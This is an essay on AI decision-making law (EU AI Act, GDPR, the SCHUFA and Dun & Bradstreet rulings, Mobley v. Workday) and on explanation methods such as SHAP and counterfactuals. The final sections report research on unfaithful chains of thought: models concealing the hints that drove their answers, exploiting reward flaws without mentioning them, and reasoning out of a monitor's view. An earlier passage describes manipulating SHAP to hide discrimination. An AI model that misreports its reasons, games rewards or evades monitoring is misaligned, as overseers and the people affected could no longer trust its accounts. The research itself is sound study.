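The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish decisions from recommendations. A decision is a conclusion or choice that takes effect without any human intervention. A recommendation, such as a candidate to hire, goes to a human for evaluation, but it becomes a decision if software applies it automatically. Even with the same model and the same applicant's file, the bank's "refuse" mark is a recommendation if a clerk evaluates it and a decision if a program sends the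 letter.

So the CJEU can call a score a decision even if a human step follows it, while the Commission would do so only if none did. This conflict matters less under the AI Act than under Article 22. All four kinds of output can bring a system within the Act, and credit scoring is high-risk either way, but the applicant has no rights under Article 22 unless she can point to a decision.

The Act also uses "autonomy" in a much weaker sense than usual, to mean some degree of independence from human involvement. The Commission gives the example of a system that needs a person to enter its inputs by hand but then generates an output that nobody manually controls or exactly specifies. The bank's scoring model therefore counts as autonomous even if a clerk types in three numbers and presses a key. Only systems designed to work entirely under manual control lack autonomy in this sense.

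Philosophers usually mean something far more demanding by "autonomy" than the Act does, such as Kant's idea of giving oneself the moral law. A washing machine that finishes its cycle unattended has some independence from human intervention, and it is outside the Act only because it fails other parts of the definition of an AI system. A company that describes its product as autonomous in the Act's sense has not admitted that the product makes its own choices or shown that people at the company lacked control.

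"Infers" is the more selective word. The Commission applies it to how developers build a system as well as how it runs, so deriving a model from past loans counts as inference. The Commission also includes systems that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. People may have written all the rules in these expert systems, so the Act's boundary does not quite match the line between written rules and learned components.

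The guidelines are hard to follow near that boundary. The Commission lists search among the methods that can make a system AI, but it excludes a chess program that searches through moves and rates positions with a hand-written formula. Dennett's chess computer is probably not an AI system under this reading.

A more practical problem for the bank is that the formula that produced the 19% is a logistic regression, a statistical method lenders have used for decades. The Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It reasons that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing, and treats long use as a sign of this.

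Read broadly, this passage excludes logistic regression from the Act, along with many credit scoring models now in use, but read narrowly, it excludes only software that makes such calculations faster. The narrow reading fits better with the rest of the document, where the Commission treats learning from labelled examples as an AI technique and gives fraud detection as an example. It also fits the Act, which lists credit scoring as high-risk. Still, a bank with a simple model could cite the passage to argue that the Act does not apply to it, and only the CJEU can give a binding answer. Article 22 would apply either way, because it does not depend on whether the software is AI.

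### British, Californian and proposed European tests

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

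Parliament also changed the rules that apply once an output counts as a decision. A British bank may now generally make significant decisions about people by machine, as long as it tells them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply if the decision draws on sensitive data, such as health records. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after Brexit.

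Rules that California's privacy regulator completed in 2025 apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

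An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance because its output is a key factor. This was close to the CJEU's "draws strongly" test, but the regulator dropped it. The Californian rules therefore don't cover a score to which a careful human reviewer gives heavy weight.

The EU has not enacted any change to Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission's proposal would move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. The draft that EDRi welcomed in March seemed to leave the article unchanged, but a draft from the Council of the EU (2026) dated 21 May contained a new version. The May draft kept the applicant's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions and included a recital under which a decision can count as necessary for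 a contract even if a human could have taken it.

If that recital let the bank automate refusals under the contract exception without showing that humans were unable to do the work, the bank would have less legal reason to involve a clerk. The applicant could still ask for human intervention afterwards. Article 22 would keep the words "decision" and "solely", so the SCHUFA judgment would remain relevant to who owes her those rights.

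The Council has since agreed its negotiating position, but White explains that talks can start only once the European Parliament agrees its own. In mid-November, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the GDPR changes as proposals.

### One thousand applications

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 loan applications and its clerks depart from the score 12 times. We can't tell from this 98.8% agreement rate whether the clerks are rubber-stamping the score. They might check only for typing errors and find 12. Or they might read every file, have the authority to overrule the score, and agree with it 988 times because the model is good.

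| Rule | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, if the decision is the bank's refusal | Solely automated, except perhaps in the 12 cases | Not solely automated |
| Article 22, if an outside agency supplies the score | The score is probably a decision | Open to dispute |
| UK test | No meaningful human involvement in the 988 cases | Meaningful human involvement |
| California test | Replaces human decision-making | Does not replace it |
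| AI Act | High-risk use | High-risk use |

The British and Californian results depend on what the clerks did, which cannot be determined from the number 12. A regulator would need to know how long they spent on each file, what information they saw and whether their managers discouraged departures. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers with enough time, information and freedom to depart actually review the files. The British test also applies to each decision separately, so if a clerk at Bank A spent an hour on one difficult file, that decision might count as human while the rest remained automated.

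The SCHUFA test depends more on how closely refusals follow the scores, and 98.8% is the wrong figure for that because the Wiesbaden court's finding concerned people with low scores. If the model marked 200 of the 1,000 applications "refuse" and the clerks approved 12 of them, a low score led to refusal in 188 cases, or 94%. If it marked only 40, the same 12 approvals would mean refusal in 28 cases, or 70%, which is hardly "almost all". If the clerks had instead refused 12 people whom the model would have accepted, every low score would have led to a refusal. The CJEU gave no percentage at which a score becomes a decision.

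Bank B is the difficult case under SCHUFA. Its refusals follow the scores as closely as Bank A's, but its clerks might have reached the same results without seeing the scores. The CJEU did not have to distinguish agreeing with a score from relying on it. Bank B could gather evidence on whether its clerks rely on the score by hiding it from them in a sample of files. If the clerks still refused nearly all the same people, the bank would have a good argument that it does not draw strongly on the score.

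California's test would often not apply to a bank in the state. The regulator lists lending among significant decisions, but the underlying statute exempts personal data subject to the federal financial privacy law, which covers most consumer loan files at banks. The comparison still shows how the test works, and the same reasoning would apply to an employer sorting 1,000 job applications.

Assuming the model counts as AI, the AI Act row is the same for both banks because the high-risk class depends on the system's purpose. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas that do not materially influence decisions, but not if they profile people, as credit scoring does. Bank B's careful clerks would help it meet the human oversight duties when those begin to apply, but its model would still be high-risk.

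### Mobley v. Workday

A US court has considered a similar chain in hiring. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, which many employers use to handle applications, and was rejected every time. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

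Workday answered that it only supplied software, much as SCHUFA had said that it only supplied scores. US employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers and employment agencies, but it also covers an employer's agents. According to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 12 July 2024 that Mobley could not sue Workday as an employment agency but could sue it as an agent of the employers. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found no support for the idea that Workday recruited candidates, but found it plausible that its customers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting candidates or moving them forward.

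"Agent" in the legal sense means someone who acts on another's behalf, and the alleged agent here is Workday, not its software, so Lin did not need to decide whether the software chose anyone. She still considered what it did, because a supplier whose product merely applied the employer's criteria would be hard to call a delegate. She thought Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She also worried, as the CJEU had about credit agencies, that treating software and human decision-makers differently could severely weaken the law's protection.

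In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of a larger group. Mobley had proposed defining the group as applicants aged 40 and over who had used Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been denied employment recommendations, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. They claim disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

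Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin said common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, however much weight particular employers gave its recommendations. In the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, the weight given to the software's output determined whether there was a decision at all. Lin was addressing a different question, in a preliminary ruling on whether applicants could sue together. But if her approach stands, a supplier will not be able to split up a claim just by showing that some of its customers reviewed the recommendations carefully.

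In January 2026, Workday again tried to narrow the case by arguing that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts had held the same, but Lin disagreed. On 1 June, Workday won a ruling that attorney-client privilege protected its bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That may make it harder for the applicants to prove what the software did.

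On 22 June Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the link to California was the allegation that Workday designs, develops and operates its screening tools there. Law360 reports that on 6 July she refused to let Workday take the age-law question straight to the appeals court, because an immediate appeal would not advance the case. The suit continues before her. She has ruled on whether the claims can proceed, but the applicants still have to prove that employers delegated the screening to Workday and that its tools discriminated.

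## What counts as explaining a decision to the person affected?

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score, it told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the operator had turned her down as a bad risk.

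The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information or properly explained why it couldn't. The company sent her nothing more, but the Vienna city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

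### What the CJEU required

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The judges reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their rights to give their side and contest an automated decision. People can hardly do either without knowing the reasons for the decision.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, her data and the value she had received for each factor. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also held that a complicated calculation does not excuse a company from explaining its decision. The formula in the loan example, z = −4 + 3d + 0.8m − 0.1y, is complete and correct, but few applicants could work out from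 it why the bank refused them.

The judges suggested that a court might accept a simpler explanation that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the bank could tell the loan applicant that it would have lent her the money if she had missed one payment instead of two.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, reporting what really produced the output. CK could not verify this herself. The expert had proposed giving her a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, but such a list contains other people's data and perhaps trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company that objects on these grounds must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as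 a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act deals separately with what the supplier must tell the bank and what the bank must tell the applicant. Article 13, set out on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires a high-risk system to come with instructions that help the deployer, here the bank, interpret its output. The instructions cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its technical ability to provide information that helps explain an output. They are useful to a bank choosing a model, but they don't explain why a particular applicant was refused, and Article 13 gives the applicant no right to see them.

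According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must give an affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the article can cover a refusal by a clerk who studied the file carefully and used the system's score as one piece of evidence.

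Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may add little to the GDPR in practice. That seems right for fully automated refusals, but the GDPR right often does not cover decisions that a human seriously reviews, and Article 86 adds something in those cases. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. Article 86 does not mention challenges, but the CJEU could read that purpose into it, as it did with the GDPR.

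It is unclear whether Article 86 already helps the loan applicant. In the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the postponement to December 2027 covers Article 13 but not Article 86, so Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed. A bank could argue that until those rules apply, no credit-scoring model is high-risk, so nobody has a right under Article 86.

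### Dividing a score among its causes

Neither law prescribes a method for working out an explanation. Engineers mostly use two, and the first, feature attribution, divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose that a lender's model gives these risk scores:

| High debt | Missed payment | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 20 |
| No | Yes | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 60 |

An applicant with both debt and a missed payment scores 60, which is 50 points more than someone with neither. How many of those points are due to her debt depends on which problem we add first. If we add the debt first, it raises the score from 10 to 20, or 10 points. If we add it after the missed payment, it raises the score from 30 to 60, or 30 points.

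The Shapley value takes the average over all the orders in which the factors could be added. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. For factor j out of d factors, it is

φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j) − v(J) ]

The sum is over every set J of the other factors, |J| is the number of factors in the set, and v(J) is the score when only those factors are present. With two factors, each bracketed fraction is ½:

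- Debt: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20
- Missed payment: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30

The two values add up to 50, so the method accounts for every point. Debt alone adds 10 points and a missed payment alone adds 20. The remaining 20 arise only when both are present, and the formula splits them equally, which is a reasonable convention but not one the model requires.

With a real model, there is usually no way to leave a factor out. SHAP, the most widely used software for this purpose, instead replaces the applicant's value with values from other people's files and averages the results, so the answer depends on who those people are. In the bank's formula, the applicant's one year in her job adds −0.1 × (1 − 6) = 0.5 to z if the comparison group averages six years. If everyone in the group has also been in their job for a year, it adds nothing, and the bank could truthfully report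 either figure.

### Finding a change that would reverse the outcome

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. In the usual version, the software looks for the nearest alternative:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Here x is the applicant's file and x′ is an altered copy. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 25. Without the missed payment, the applicant would score 20 and get the loan, but without the high debt she would score 30 and still be refused. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment.

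The two methods give different information, and it is easy to mistake one kind for the other. An applicant who learns that the missed payment contributed 30 points might subtract them from her score of 60, get 30, and conclude that the lender would have refused her anyway. In fact, she would have scored 20 without the missed payment, because her debt would then have added only 10 points.

Raising the lender's cutoff from 25 to 35 leaves the Shapley values at 20 and 30, because they explain the score, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. The counterfactuals do change, since removing either problem would now be enough. With a cutoff of 15, she would have to remove both.

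Several counterfactuals can be true at once. The bank's model would have accepted the woman who wanted €8,000 if she had missed one fewer payment, if debt had taken 25% of her income instead of 35%, or if she had been in her job for four years instead of one. Each of the last two changes brings her estimated risk down to about 14.8%, just under the cutoff. The bank could give her the explanation that sounds most reasonable, or the one she is least likely to dispute. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) is about this kind of selection.

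Choosing the "nearest" change still requires somebody to decide whether one missed payment is a bigger change than three years in a job. She also can't go back and make the missed payment on time, although she may be able to pay off some debt.

### When explanations disagree

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlation between methods widely treated as interchangeable was below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the factors in the same order of importance, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

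The 2026 paper replies that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so they should be expected to disagree. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same comparison group and have run long enough to give stable answers before treating a disagreement as a fault. This is sound advice for engineers, but it does not help an applicant who receives one list of "main factors" and does not know that another method would have produced a different list.

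In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) kept the explanation method fixed and varied the model. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons between models that made the same predictions, the SHAP feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of pairs. The rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between decision trees and linear models.

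The table of risk scores shows why. In a linear model, the Shapley value of a factor is its weight times the applicant's distance from the average, so her debt counts for the same amount whether or not she has missed a payment. A decision tree can learn that debt matters more after a missed payment. Thackshanaramana also proves that, if the real relationship contains such an interaction, more data does not eliminate the gap between the two types of model.

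Two models can reach the same decision by different calculations, and faithful explanations should then differ too, so SHAP is not at fault when they do. But "your debt was the main factor" is therefore a fact about the model the bank bought. Another supplier's model might have refused the same woman mainly because of her missed payments.

### Manipulated explanations

A dishonest supplier can exploit the way SHAP fills gaps. The software mixes one person's data with another's, creating applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in her job. A supplier could build a model that discriminates by nationality on real files but not on impossible ones. Since many of SHAP's test cases are impossible, the explanation may not reveal the discrimination. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in 2020 against SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the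 area around one case.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, later proved a related result for a simple case in which two features always move together in the real data. Developers can give a model the SHAP values they want, without affecting its predictions about real cases, by changing it only for combinations of the features that never occur. The paper also cites work showing that such explanations are hard to audit afterwards. A regulator who sees only the explanations may therefore miss the deception. This is a good reason to let regulators and courts examine the model, as the CJEU's approach to trade secrets allows.

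### What an attribution cannot tell the applicant

An applicant most wants to know whether a change would help her, and even an honest and exact attribution may not answer that. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear if a factor that acts independently of the others gets the contribution it would get by itself.

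Suppose that someone uses the attribution to guess whether raising a feature slightly would raise the risk score. Let a be her chance of being right in the worst case when the true answer is yes, and b her chance in the worst case when it is no. For any moderately flexible class of models, the theorem gives

a + b ≤ 1

The applicant could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives ½ + ½, or by always answering yes, which gives 1 + 0. The proof works because an attribution depends partly on how the model treats people very unlike her. Changing the model for those people can give her attribution any value without changing how the model treats applicants like her. For example, an attribution might correctly report that her short time in the job raised her score compared with the average applicant. If the model has learned that risk peaks in the second year, another six months in the job would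 raise her score further.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tables (including one on credit approval) and three image collections. They took 20 examples from each dataset and varied individual features by up to 10% of their range to see how the networks actually responded. SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

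These were small networks, and the result does not apply to a linear model, where all the methods recover the weights correctly. People who receive an explanation will use it to decide what to change, though a defender of SHAP could fairly say that it was built to divide up a score, not to predict the effect of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to ten features, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features, but testing a credit model with a few inputs takes little computation.

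Günther and colleagues are also pessimistic about counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions about other cases that the outcome alone left open. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A counterfactual is also uninformative for these trees unless it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, and the rules of thumb that software uses in practice don't guarantee this. Collecting more explanations doesn't help. Both methods become informative for shallow trees if the recipient knows the tree is shallow.

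This standard is strict because it counts only what the recipient can conclude with certainty. It also undervalues what a counterfactual tells her about the one case it describes. If the bank promises to lend to her once debt takes 25% of her income and nothing else has changed, she has learned something useful, however irregularly the model behaves in other cases. The promise no longer covers her if she returns with debt at 24% and a new job. With the bank's three weights she can work out how much the new job will count against her, but with a very complex model she cannot safely assume that even the lower debt will help.

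### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would be as complex as the black box itself. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

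Rudin also argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief, at least when the data are a table of meaningful facts such as those in a loan file. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A few written-out rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

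Recent mathematical work gives her some support. Günther and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture that a model can have useful explanations for every case only if it is already simple. If the conjecture is right, a bank that buys a complicated model and plans to explain it afterwards may be unable to do so.

One reply is that accuracy matters to applicants too. If a complex model wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 people who would have repaid, and the best readable model wrongly refuses 50, then choosing the readable model means ten more people would be refused loans for the sake of clearer explanations. Rudin can answer that developers should first check whether the difference exists, since they often assume it without trying to build a good readable model. That seems reasonable to ask of a bank, whose data are mostly tables.

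Another reply is that a statistician can read some models that mean nothing to an applicant. The CJEU recognised this when it held that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation. Even a readable structure may not be enough. In a generalised additive model, each factor contributes separately through its own curve, which an engineer can plot and inspect, but Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for these models too if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged.

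Rudin's proposal is least practical for language models, because no short list of rules can process payslips and emails as the bank's agent does. But the bank could use the agent only to collect documents, and use a readable model to assess them and decide who gets a loan. This would leave the refusal open to inspection.

### Causes and justifications

Suppose the applicant missed her payments because the bank's own website was down. SHAP would still show that the missed payments raised her score, and a counterfactual would still show that she would have got the loan without them. Both would correctly identify the causes of the score, but she wants to know whether those causes were a good reason to refuse her.

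The factors that explain a borrower's risk score are causes of the score, but not necessarily of default. If the model gives debt a positive weight, paying off debt will lower her score, but it may or may not make her more likely to repay. The model learned only that borrowers with more debt had defaulted more often.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates recourse, in which a person changes her situation to get a better decision, from contestation, in which she argues that the decision was wrong. In its example, a lender rejects an applicant because she lives in a neighbourhood with many defaults. She could move, but she might reasonably object that her neighbours' debts are not hers. The paper argues that counterfactual explanations and LIME are of limited use for such an objection.

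The earlier table shows why if we replace "high debt" with "lives in a poor neighbourhood" and keep the numbers and the cutoff of 25. The applicant would get the loan if she had not missed the payment, but would still be refused if only her address were different. A lender that tells her the single change that would have secured the loan will therefore mention only the missed payment. She will not learn that her address added points to her score, although its Shapley value is 20. Here the attribution is more useful to her because it reveals something she could object to, but it does not show whether the lender was entitled to use her address.

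She may also need evidence that no explanation contains. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant who is told she has "insufficient credit history" but cannot check whether this is accurate or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert wanted for CK would have helped with such a comparison. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that knowing how uncertain the model is about a case can help, though this is not really an explanation. If the bank's 19% could easily have been 13%, the applicant has a good argument for asking a person to review the decision.

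A justification for the refusal would have to come from the bank's policy. Suppose the bank earns €1,200 on an €8,000 loan if the borrower repays it and loses €6,800 if she defaults. It breaks even when the risk of default is 1,200 / (1,200 + 6,800) = 15%, which is where the risk manager set the cutoff. This applicant's risk is 19%, so the bank expects to lose 0.19 × 6,800 − 0.81 × 1,200 = €320 by lending to her.

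That is a reason, and neither SHAP nor a counterfactual would have produced it. The applicant can also argue with it. She might say that the missed payments were the bank's fault, that 81% of people with her score repay, or that she would accept a higher interest rate. The model cannot weigh these points unless someone has included them in its input, so she needs to reach a person at the bank who can change the decision.

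## Are a model's stated reasons the reasons it acts on?

Unlike the bank's scoring model, its agent can write out its reasons. Suppose the chain of thought for the applicant's file reads: "The payslip is missing and she has already had a reminder, so I can't complete the file. Refuse." A loan officer would conclude that the missing payslip led to the refusal. But the agent could have written the same text if her postcode had been the deciding factor, and the officer could not tell the difference by reading it more carefully.

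Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones it acts on matters on all three views of AI decisions. Someone who thinks that AI systems choose nothing still needs the agent's log to find out which person or company caused a harm, and the log is unreliable evidence if the system misreports its reasons. A court that assigns the refusal to the bank may also read the log to see what the bank could have prevented. The functional view is weaker for a model that acts the same way when its stated reasons no longer hold. Such a model is also a poor candidate for authorship, because it has no real reasons to give.

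### Planting a hint

Researchers usually cannot observe a model's real reason for an answer directly, so they introduce one. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should include it.

Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. In the worst case, the planted hints cut accuracy by 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

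Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. These ranged from innocent ones, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably (A), to a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models switched to the hinted option, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space did not cause the omissions.

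Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let them score points without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

How often a model acknowledges what influenced its answer depends heavily on the test. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So nobody can assume that a rate measured in one test will hold in others. A bank that tested its agent with misleading notes in the file might get a reassuring result and still know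 little about how the agent reports useful notes.

A planted hint is also an unusual kind of reason, so models may be more candid in ordinary work. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested this by looking for contradictions without planting hints. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite when the question names the rivers in reverse order. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less often than other models, but none was entirely faithful.

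Another kind of test changes the model's reasoning instead of the question. Researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes work by Lanham and colleagues in which models could still reach the correct answer after such changes, so in those cases the answer did not depend on the text that seemed to lead to it.

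### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Developers monitor a model's chain of thought, usually with a second model, to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But it works only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text, and a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may leave that reasoning out.

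In November 2026, an OpenAI team that included Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined what makes this more likely. The researchers measured how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well models can control what their chain of thought shows. They found that unwritten reasoning improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text:

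perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(i) )

Here p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Developers work to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable. One plausible reason is that a model can better predict the text after a hard problem if it has partly solved the problem before writing any of that text.

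draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the correlation and asked all the leading developers to publish their own figures. Architecture matters too. The post cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes text through the same layers several times before producing a token. If the bank moved its agent to such a model, the log might shrink to a line or two while the weighing of the file went on inside.

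In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that they got worse at it with more training after pretraining. But by November, Pachocki's team had reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase this control. The team calls both of its measures imperfect proxies, since a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so, but it expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

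Training can also make a model's chain of thought easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for retaining as much information as possible about the output that follows. The method substantially restored monitoring in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and improved it in models they had not altered in this way. That would help the bank more than the applicant. If the agent wrote "I'm going to refuse this one" before every refusal, a monitor could predict its acts perfectly, but the applicant still wouldn't know why it refused her.

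### Tracing an addition

Some researchers trace a model's computation instead of relying on the text it writes. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers trained a substitute network to reproduce the work of the model's layers. Its units are mostly inactive and often correspond to something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6". For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active unit affected later units and the answer. They then suppressed or swapped some of these units in the original model to check that its output changed as these calculations predicted.

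For one prompt, 36 + 59, the diagram showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5, and together the two routes gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach (add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens), but it had not used that method. The model probably learned to add in whatever way gave correct predictions, and learned to explain addition from people's explanations of it. Ordinary training doesn't force those two abilities to agree. There is no sign that the model had access to its true method and concealed it, so it would be wrong to call its explanation a lie.

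In a worse case from the same paper, the researchers asked the model for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, but wrote that it was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. The trace showed that it had started from the user's 4 and worked backwards to find a cosine that would produce it.

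Tracing is slow and incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those diagrams captured only part of what the model did. An addition problem is a few tokens long, while an agent's file can run to hundreds of thousands. For now, the method can show that a stated reason is false in a simple case, but it can't check the reasons a model gives for refusing a loan.

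### Asking a model about its own states

The addition example might suggest that models know nothing about their own workings. Two experiments from 2025 found that they sometimes know a little.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as loans or flats according to randomly chosen weights for each factor. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights. When the researchers then asked how much each factor mattered, the model gave moderately accurate answers. Further training on such questions made its answers more accurate, even about choices that this training had not covered.

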